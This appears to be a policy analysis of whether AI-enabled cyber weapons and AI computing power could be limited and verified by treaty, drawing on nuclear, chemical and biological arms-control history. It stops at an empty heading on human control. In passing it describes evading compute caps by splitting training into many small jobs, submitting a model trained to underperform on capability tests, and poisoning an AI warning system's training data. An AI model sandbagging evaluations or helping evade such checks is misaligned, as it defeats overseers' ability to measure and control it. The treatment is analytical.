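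The IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991 because its inspectors visited only the places Iraq had declared. Many states have since accepted wider inspections. A more basic drawback of the NPT as a model for controlling cyber weapons is that it mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to let the IAEA inspect their arsenals.

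New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, restrained states that already had the weapon. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) gives the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total. Satellites could watch silos and submarine ports, and inspectors visited bases to check a sample of missiles against the other side's declarations. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile but not examine them. This was enough because missiles are hard to hide, and a few extra warheads would hardly matter between arsenals of that size.

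Even nuclear inspection has unsolved problems. To verify a treaty that limited individual warheads, including those in storage, inspectors would need equipment that could expose a fake without revealing how a real warhead works. They would also need to be sure that their hosts had not tampered with the equipment, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes as an open problem.

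The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. It has to allow for an enormous civilian industry, so it defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds an amount that fits that use. The treaty also lists dangerous chemicals and sets thresholds for reporting them, which gives inspectors something more concrete than purpose to check. The inspectors' organisation, the OPCW, confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

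This is encouraging for anyone who wants to define a cyber weapon by its purpose, but the chemical definition depends heavily on quantity. A pesticide factory would struggle to justify a warehouse full of nerve agent, whereas a single copy of an exploit is enough for either an attack or a legitimate security test. Small quantities have caused trouble for the chemical ban too. In 2018, a year after Russia had finished destroying its declared stock, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, an accusation Russia denied.

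The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's true size only from defectors. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

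| | Definition | Something to count | Detecting cheating in time | Safe inspections | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Clear for bombs, blurred for fuel plants | Kilograms of nuclear material | Good at declared sites, weaker at secret ones | Mostly | Strong for most members |
| New START | Clear | Missiles, bombers and their warheads | Good | Yes, within agreed limits | Strong until the 2020s |
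| Chemical Weapons Convention | By purpose, with lists | Tonnes of chemicals | Good for large stocks, poor for small ones | Mostly, with protection for trade secrets | Strong for most members |
| Biological Weapons Convention | By purpose | Very little | Poor | None agreed | Weaker than it looked |
| Cyber weapons | Disputed | Nothing obvious | Poor | Very difficult | Weak |

Biological weapons are the closest comparison to AI-enabled cyber weapons. A small team can make one in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and can destroy its stock and later regrow it from a sample. Vaccine developers may need to study the same germs as weapon makers, much as software companies need to find the same flaws as attackers. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly kept developing them, expecting not to be caught.

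Cyber weapons are harder to ban than biological weapons in that governments find them more useful. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. Intelligence agencies use hacking tools every day, mostly to spy, and no major power has offered to stop. But a software maker can make an exploit nearly useless by repairing the flaw, without learning which governments had it. Vaccines can similarly blunt some diseases, but much more slowly.

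### When an inspection reveals too much

States seldom agree to arm less, even when doing so would save both sides money. A state could remove the fear of cheating by opening its bases to inspectors, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the inspectors might learn too much. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or to build more weapons of its own.

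Their model turns this into two thresholds. Suppose one state might arm secretly while the other watches. If we leave out the discount the model applies to future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat when

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being punished, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is the expected gain.

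Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 40 and c is 1. A battleship takes years to build, so p might be 0.05, and the formula gives a required detection chance of only about 5 percent. For an exploit that a good team might produce quickly, p could be 0.2, which raises the required chance to about 63 percent. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 30 percent chance of finding the exploit would expose the state's own defences to attack. The two sides could not then reach a deal, because the state could not safely accept the inspection its rival needs. If the safe limit were 70 percent, any detection chance between 63 and 70 percent would satisfy both.

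The history fits this reasoning fairly well. In 1922 the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see what was in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted partly because inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which its navy minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it feared that visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

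Better inspection methods can sometimes save an arms-control agreement. In negotiations with the Soviet Union over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe neutron detectors that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They add that AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence about a model's likely behaviour that all experts would accept.

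### When a weapon looks like ordinary technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why detection and secrecy conflict more for some technologies than for others. How much they conflict depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, and the more widespread the technology is, the more they learn beyond what they came to check.

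Inspection suits a uranium enrichment plant much better than a company that tests its clients' computer security. Inspectors have to enter the plant to tell whether it is making fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but once inside they can measure the uranium, and they learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. The company's staff write exploits for legitimate reasons, so inspectors there would have to read the code and ask who had ordered it. Reading the code would also show them weaknesses in the banks, ministries and military suppliers that use the same software.

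The enrichment plant has only one of the two problems, which a state can solve by letting inspectors in, but the company has both. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Of the 24 military technologies they studied, five were in this zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed on almost no limits for them. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider badly flawed because of its verification problems.

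Space technology is their most persuasive example because it moved into the dead zone over time. In 1967, when satellites did only a few things and American intelligence could tell what they were for, the superpowers agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it, and armies had come to rely on satellites for ordinary operations. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't one.

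The evidence is thinner for cyber weapons. Governments have hardly tried to negotiate a ban on building them, so it is hard to say that verification problems defeated one. The two theories also aren't independent, since Vaynman helped to write both and the second builds on the first. They still seem right about how difficult verification would be, whatever else has kept governments from seeking a ban.

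### Inspecting a stored exploit

An inspector can count a rival's missiles without making them less effective, but checking a declared stockpile of exploits means learning which flaws they use. The inspector's country could then repair those flaws in its own systems, and the exploits would no longer work against it. It could also leave the flaws open elsewhere and use them itself. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, the safe amount of inspection is therefore close to zero.

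The check would also prove very little. The country could have a forty-first exploit on a memory stick, and inspectors would not discover it by reading the other 40, however carefully. To look for it, they would have to search every government network and many private ones, which is the situation Vaynman and Volpe describe.

The Coe and Vaynman model assumes that a successful weapon will be public knowledge, because its owner will want to show it off and demand concessions. This assumption fits exploits badly, because a state that shows off a particular exploit risks losing it. Cheating is therefore harder to punish than the formula suggests, but a secret exploit is also less useful for putting pressure on a rival.

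Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. For exploits, this would mean trusting an outside body with the most valuable secrets of several intelligence agencies. The NSA could not keep its own tools from the Shadow Brokers, and a shared collection would be a target for capable spy services.

Cryptography might remove the need for such a body. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states find out which flaws they hold in common. Each state lists its flaws in a standard form that includes the type of mistake, the product and the faulty function. The states' computers then compare the lists through a joint calculation that keeps the entries hidden. A state learns only that at least one other participant holds the same flaw, not which one. Because others could use that flaw against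 the state's own networks, the state has less reason to keep it secret and may choose to have it repaired.

An early version stored scrambled descriptions of flaws in a shared record. This was insecure because a participant could guess descriptions, scramble them the same way and look for matches without the others noticing. The joint calculation is designed to prevent this. However, it cannot detect whether a state has withheld any flaws, and it could miss a match if two states describe the same flaw differently. ExTRUST could therefore shrink stockpiles but could not verify a limit on them. It might become more useful if many governments used similar AI models to look for flaws, because they would probably find more of the same ones.

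Unlike an exploit, an AI agent built for attack would still be useful after inspectors had watched it work, because it could go on to find flaws they had never seen. Its owner might therefore risk less by demonstrating it in a sealed test network than by handing over an exploit. But the inspectors would learn only what that copy could do on that day, and a model that software makers use to repair flaws might perform just as well in the same test. To learn more, they would need the agent's weights or instructions, and few states would let a rival examine either.

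### Proposals for a cyber treaty

Some proposals avoid these difficulties by limiting the use of cyber weapons rather than their possession, though this raises different questions. INSS's *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* reports that Richard Clarke, who had advised three American presidents on security, called for a cyber arms control treaty in 2010. His book *Cyber War* took the early US–Soviet missile talks as its model, but the treaty it outlined would mostly have restricted attacks on civilian targets and would not have restricted spying.

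In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would report software flaws to the makers instead of storing them, and would restrain their development of cyber weapons. Microsoft would benefit from such a treaty, since governments store flaws they find in its products. The treaty would also be among the hardest to verify, because a state could keep a flaw secret and claim that it had never found it.

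*Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* argues that the obstacles to a cyberwar treaty are serious but that other weapons treaties have overcome comparable ones. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* gives a good historical reason for hope. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test from its radioactive traces in 1949, but better sensors led to agreements only once people rethought what an agreement should cover. The best example is probably the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, underwater and in space, where other countries could detect them, but allowed underground tests, which were easier to confuse with earthquakes.

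A cyber treaty could copy this approach by covering only what outsiders can see. Helene Pleil and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, and concluded that traditional arms control does not fit cyber tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*. Pleil suggests regulating how states use the tools instead. Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about technologies in the dead zone, but acknowledge that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

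### Whether to agree early

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026), written by the organisers of a new initiative, argues that governments, AI companies and security experts must shape military AI together before today's choices limit what they can do later. The agreement on nuclear weapons in orbit supports acting early, because it was reached while satellites were still easy to tell apart, and the chance for a wider deal later disappeared.

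Waiting can also help countries reach an agreement, as it did with missiles. The United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, when the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union rejected the proposed inspections, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles, unlike space rockets, were kept in underground silos, so American officials stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first limits.

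Cyber weapons seem unlikely to change in the same helpful way, because an AI model that gets better at attack usually gets better at defence too. It may also be too late for an early agreement on them, since Vaynman and Volpe place them in the dead zone from 1969 onwards. The case for acting early is stronger for the chips and data centres that run AI, which are still large and relatively few.

Even supporters of arms control disagree about the timing. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to start work on verification now, but they think it may be too soon for a treaty because governments are still deciding how to use AI in their armed forces. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 2026 paper that people often exaggerate how much the speed of AI matters. It said armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would stay relevant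 for years. That is plausible for nuclear forces, the paper's subject, but less so for state-linked hackers, who took up the ARTEX framework within months of its release.

### The sceptics' case

Borghard and Lonergan make the best-known case against cyber arms control treaties in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018). Both worked at the US Army Cyber Institute. Their first objection is that cyber strength is hard to measure, and states cannot balance arsenals they cannot count. Software is easy to copy, and one cyber weapon may work against many targets while another works against only one. It is also hard to imagine how a treaty could limit the skill of a state's hackers. The technology changes so fast that an agreement might be out of date before anyone signed it.

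The argument about monitoring is stronger. People can write malware almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and no government would agree to that. During the Cold War, states could watch each other's missiles by satellite without interfering with them. The cyber equivalent is to break into the other side's network, and the victim cannot easily tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, spying or preparing an attack. Given how the United States reacted to Volt Typhoon, it would probably not accept treaty monitoring as an explanation for a similar intrusion.

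Their last objection is that a treaty would be hard to enforce. A victim would have to work out who had broken the treaty and convince the other parties, perhaps long after the violation. Choosing a proportionate punishment for entirely digital damage would also be difficult.

AI has changed part of this argument. In 2018 many cyber weapons were specialised. A frontier model can attack many kinds of system, and outsiders such as AISI can measure how well it does so. This makes strength easier to compare in principle, but AISI tests models that companies choose to share, and an intelligence service has no reason to submit its own. The objection about pace has become stronger because models now improve within months.

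The objection about inspections applies mainly to a ban on building or holding cyber weapons rather than using them, because the victim of an attack notices it without inspecting anyone. Borghard and Lonergan still recommend cooperation through confidence-building measures. *Confidence Building Measures* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) also presents these measures as a way to strengthen norms.

Some sceptics distrust arms control in general. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States hesitates to punish opponents who break agreements because it is anxious to protect those agreements. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty but did not withdraw until 2019. A state that cheated on a cyber treaty could expect an even slower response,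 because the evidence would be more disputed and harder to publish.

### The setbacks of 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The INF Treaty and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe had already collapsed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia stopped taking part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row, although its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

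These failures do not show that verification is impossible. Perry World House blames the end of New START mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American fears that the US arsenal was too small to deter both China and Russia. The two governments knew how to count each other's missiles but no longer wanted to. The NPT also remains in force, and IAEA inspections do not depend on agreement at review conferences.

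The setbacks still make a cyber treaty less likely, because governments that will not renew limits they know how to verify are unlikely to accept cyber limits that they don't know how to verify. A crisis could change this. The first superpower agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides came close to nuclear war. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can also make arms control possible.

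Even with a new political opening, the number of states involved would be a problem. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear powers of similar strength. A cyber treaty would need China from the start, and probably also Israel, Iran and North Korea, which all have capable hackers. Each would have its own secrets to protect from inspectors, and North Korea would also have to give up hacking that is one of its main sources of foreign money.

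## Whether limits on AI computing power could be verified

Inspectors may be able to count the chips a state needs for its next generation of cyber weapons, even though they cannot count its exploits. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Few factories can make these chips, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. The strongest reply to premise 5 is that states could limit the training instead of the weapons, if the best cyber weapons depend on frontier models.

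*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls robust agreements on creating cyber weapons infeasible because states can develop and store them in secret. But it concludes that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, although they cannot do so today. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split training among many small sites.

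### Declaring chips and finding hidden ones

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train any single model. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Each government would begin by declaring its AI chips and where it keeps them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds good precedents for this. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A registry could track each chip from manufacture to disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could compare the plants' output with what governments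 had declared.

They would then have to look for undeclared chips, and the nuclear record suggests they could miss some. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from the IAEA's early inspections, and Baker recounts that Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same system. The wider inspections that began in the 1990s have had no known major failure, but only Iran is known to have seriously tested them. These inspections are also slow. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still working out whether 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

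Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, infrared cameras can detect its heat, and electricity records show how much power it draws. None of these proves that the centre is being used to train an AI model, since climate simulations also use a great deal of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors would therefore also need human sources. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but add that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Whistleblowers would be hard to find in a military cyber unit, which vets its staff and punishes leaks.

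### Checking a training run without seeing the model

At the declared sites, the chips or devices attached to them would record each training run, periodically saving the model's weights and calculating a short digital fingerprint of them. The owner would keep the weights and give inspectors only the fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment, because the owner cannot later substitute different weights without changing it.

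The owner would later take the full records to a data centre that both governments had inspected and neither controlled alone. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the fingerprints, repeat a sample of the training to check the results, and add up the operations. They would also compare the total with what the site's chips could have done in that time, since a large gap might mean a hidden run. The inspectors would learn whether the run complied but would not see the model. Either government could wipe the machines if it feared a break-in.

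Part of this already works on a small scale. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without exposing the data. Demonstrations of this kind use technologies such as confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for checks on commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China, the two countries this treaty would have to bind.

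The table shows how much of the scheme is ready, based mainly on Ansari's ratings. "Exists" means that the method is in use somewhere, though not necessarily in an AI treaty.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres and chip factories | Check declarations | Exists |
| Satellite images, heat and power monitoring | Find large hidden sites | Exists, but cannot identify AI training alone |
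| Customs data | Trace smuggled chips | Exists |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Find hidden sites and false records | Exists in other fields |
| Chip registry | Account for every chip | Proposed; needs engineering but no new science |
| Timed signals that show roughly where a chip is | Detect moved chips | Proposed; some current chips could support it |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Find undeclared runs | Prototype; 95 percent accurate with cooperative users |
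| Confidential computing | Run checks on secret data | Exists commercially; unproven for whole training runs |
| Records that inspectors can partly replay | Confirm how a model was trained | Proposed; research protocols only |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Confirm what a site computed | Proposed |
| Meters built into chips | Count operations | Proposed; no working prototype |
| Neutral data centre | Compare records with fingerprints | Proposed; major security problems unsolved |
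| Joint cryptographic approval of each large run | Prevent forbidden training | Proposed; speculative |

Existing verification methods are mostly good at finding facilities, and most of the methods that would show what happened inside them have not been built. Meters built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to estimates that Ansari cites. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American meter did nothing else. External devices could be simpler and easier to inspect, and might take only months to build and install.

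A state with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its meter, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware, following the model of nuclear inspections.

Baker's history also suggests starting verification before the technology for it is complete. The first nuclear inspections covered only research reactors, and governments accepted wider ones after years of experience. A chip registry without limits on computing power could provide similar experience, although a government might refuse even that if it expected stricter rules to follow.

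### Limits for military AI alone

A limit on all large models would restrict hospitals and universities along with armies. In June 2026 Fujimoto and Benz suggested that states instead monitor, and perhaps limit, only the computing power behind military AI. They say researchers still need to test their hypothesis that computing power predicts danger better for military systems than for AI in general.

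Gupta and Reddie give examples that count against the hypothesis. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Training software on a dataset of Chinese origin to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers also takes little computing power. But recognising a ship is a narrower task than breaking into an unfamiliar network. In AISI's tests, the largest advances in cyber capability have come from frontier models, so the hypothesis may be closer to the truth for cyber weapons than for targeting systems.

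Deciding which systems are military is harder. Fujimoto and Benz count any system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Under that definition, the limit would cover Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, but probably not China's civilian Ministry of State Security. A government could therefore avoid the limit by moving its attack programme to a civilian agency. A commercial model would also become military only when armed forces began to use it, after its training had finished.

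Inspectors could instead examine the AI system itself. Thousands of labelled pictures of enemy radar in the training data would identify a targeting model, but a model that finds software flaws is trained on code whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Harack suggests that a state could prove its civilian computers do only civilian work. For a flaw-finding model, the proof would have to include what happened to each flaw after the model found it, and a record of the chips' activity does not show whether anyone reported the flaw to the software's maker.

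Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that civilian and military AI are technically hard to tell apart. Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of work, states could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree.

### Adapting or running a model that already exists

A state may not need a large training run to make a cyber weapon. It could instead fine-tune a lawful civilian model, which means training it a little further for a particular task. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model at the treaty limit, that is under 10^24 operations. Ordinary companies also fine-tune models every day. If the model was already capable enough, the state could skip this step.

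Running a model for a single attack can take far less computing power than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training uses about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one), and running the model uses about two. If a model trained on 20 trillion tokens processed 100 million during an attack, the attack would use about 1/600,000 as much computing power as the training. This is consistent with the low cost of the simulated attacks in AISI's tests.

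A government that wanted to run many thousands of agents at once would need a large data centre. Inspectors might find it, but it could look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing power when they run it, so a strict limit on training would encourage them to do more of this.

A state that did want to train a new model could try to divide the work. Ansari describes a calculation by RAND researchers in which a developer hides a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Cloud companies could catch this by sharing their records, but they would have to know that the 58 customers were really one. Small companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and it is not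 clear that this method can scale to match them.

### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years. For a threshold of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, the result depends heavily on g. The last column assumes a 90-day run on Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

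| Yearly improvement | Operations needed in three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 150 |

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, close to a threefold improvement each year. Their 95 percent range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which means yearly improvements by a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8. At those rates, a level of performance that initially required 10^26 operations would require between 6.8 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 after three years.

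A sixfold improvement is slightly above the top of that range, so it is better treated as a fast scenario than as a measured rate. It is still plausible, because the estimate covers only models released up to 2023 and leaves out later advances in training models to reason. Neither rate measures skill at cyberattacks, which could improve faster or slower than skill with language.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a run that now needs 32,000 would be at the lower edge of that scope within three years. If it falls sixfold each year, the chips could fit in one room by then. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would soon have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses.

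A fixed limit would also allow the strongest legal models to keep improving. At the same two rates, a training run of 10^26 operations three years from now would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10^27 or 2.2 × 10^28 would today. Even so, the limit could slow progress considerably. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that multiplies effective computing power by twelve each year. With the limit in place, only the efficiency gain would remain, so an advance that would have taken one year would take about 2.3 years. The delay would be shorter at the sixfold rate, and longer if researchers need ever larger experiments to discover more efficient methods.

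### Rules based on intended use and effects

Gupta and Reddie think this approach measures the wrong thing. They use the phrase "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it. They would instead base the rules on their definition of weaponised AI, which depends on harmful use or the ability to cause harm. To measure that ability, they propose regularly updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as computing power.

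A rule based on dangerous abilities would cover a small model built for sabotage and could exempt a huge model that had no such abilities. A threshold on computing power gets both cases wrong and gives developers a reason to design models that fall just below it. It also gives the few companies that own large data centres more influence over what regulators count as a risk.

These are good reasons for a national regulator to prefer rules based on effects, since it can order a company to hand over a model and explain what the model is for. A treaty between rivals provides no such authority. Inspectors cannot tell what a state intends by looking at a data centre, and the effects of a cyber weapon appear only after an attack. Testing models would not solve this, because an intelligence service could withhold its best model or submit one trained to do badly.

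Baker gives an example of a rule that combines the two approaches. Developers would have to stop training a large model if it reached a set level of offensive cyber capability on an agreed test. Inspectors would choose which training runs to examine based on how much computing power they used. This rule would allow large but harmless models, though it would still miss small dangerous ones. It would also stop models that defenders want. The two governments might find it easier to agree to require stronger protection against theft and misuse for models that reached that level instead.

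### Which limits inspectors could check

If the United States and China wanted a treaty limiting AI computing power and spent several years preparing, they could probably verify a cap on the size of new training runs at large declared sites. They might also be able to verify that each large model had passed agreed tests before its developer released it widely. Each would be less confident that the other had no hidden data centre, but a site with tens of thousands of chips would be hard to build, power and staff for years without anyone noticing.

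No scheme of this kind could verify what a state does with a model it already has. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before any such treaty existed, and a limit on future training would leave a government free to use any copy it held. To check how a cyber command used its copy, inspectors would need monitoring devices on the command's own computers. The command would almost certainly refuse, and the devices would not detect a second copy on an undeclared machine. Premise 5 therefore remains true of the weapons themselves, but states could eventually verify a limit on computing power, which is one of the things they need to build stronger weapons.

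## Agreements on forbidden targets, human control and crisis communication

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would stop simulating attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at each other, but neither side gave up any ships. Governments could likewise restrict how states use AI-enabled cyber weapons without restricting the weapons themselves. They could put some targets off limits, require a person to approve certain attacks, and set up a way to communicate when something goes wrong. The five-premise argument barely addresses such agreements, because premise 5 is about limits on weapons and premise 4 treats all voluntary promises as equally tempting to break.

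### Why these agreements need less verification

A government can promise to keep its agents out of a rival's missile-warning system without handing over anything. Checking a limit on exploits, however, requires an inspector to read them, which can make them useless.

Some breaches would also be easy to detect. American and Russian operators test the hotline between their capitals every hour, so each side would soon know if the other had stopped answering. If an attack blinded a radar, its crew would notice. Covert access to networks, such as Volt Typhoon's, is much harder to detect. A broken promise to keep humans in control might never be discovered, because the victim sees what an agent did but not whether a person approved it.

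A better reason to expect compliance is that both sides could lose from a mistake, which makes cheating less attractive. Coe and Vaynman's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the earlier exploit example, the prize for cheating was worth 40, and the other side needed about a 63 percent chance of detecting the attempt. If the prize falls to 15 and nothing else changes, the cheat expects to gain 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2 and to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 even without monitoring, so the required chance of detection is zero.

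These numbers are invented, and the formula was meant for secret weapons programmes, so this is only an analogy. It also shows that such a promise would fail if a state planned a nuclear first strike, because that state would gain a great deal from being able to corrupt its rival's missile warnings. A state with no such plan gains little from this ability and could be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

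### Nuclear command and control as a forbidden target

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn a country's leaders of an attack, carry their orders to nuclear forces and prevent anyone from firing without orders. The United States said in a 2018 policy review that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. Since 2020, Russia's published policy has allowed a nuclear response to an attack on critical state or military sites if the attack would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate.

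A country may break into a rival's missile-warning network only to learn what the rival can detect. But the access needed to read the data may also let the intruder alter it or shut the network down. A country planning a first strike would want the same access, so that it could hide its missiles or delay the order to retaliate. The defenders can find the intruder's code but not the orders behind it, and in a crisis they have good reason to assume that a first strike is planned. They might disperse their missiles or let lower-ranking commanders launch them if the capital is cut off. The country that was only spying would then see what looked like preparations for war.

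The danger exists even if nobody plans an attack. In November 1979, a training program that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live American warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. An AI agent exploring such a network could cause a similar false alarm by changing something it did not understand. Using AI in the warning system itself would create another risk. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that an intruder could corrupt the training data of such a system so that the system ignored particular threats.

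The systems a ban would protect are hard to define exactly, because nuclear and conventional forces share many of them. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this "entanglement" in 2018. American satellites that warn of nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and help missile defences intercept them. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the networks that direct it may serve both purposes. In a war over Taiwan, each side would have ordinary military reasons to attack systems that the other also needed for its nuclear forces.

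A ban that covered only systems used solely for nuclear forces would be clearer, but it would leave out the systems shared with conventional forces, where a misunderstanding is most likely. A ban that covered every system with some nuclear role would require each government to give up useful wartime targets. A government could also exploit it to protect its conventional forces by running their communications through a nuclear network. A compromise might protect all missile-warning sensors and the links that carry nuclear orders, whatever else they are used for, and leave out the rest.

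India and Pakistan set a precedent in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Neither country would want to give its rival a list of its command networks, though, because the list would show spies where to look. They could describe protected functions instead, but that would lead to more arguments about what counts. New START offered narrower protection until it expired. It barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check compliance.

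There is also a respectable argument for letting states spy on these systems. A government that can see its rival is not preparing to launch has less reason to panic, and a ban on spying would take away some of that reassurance. Satellites provide part of it without entering anyone's network, but probably not all. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much they learn from such intrusions, so it is hard to say how much they would lose under a ban.

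### Pledges of human control

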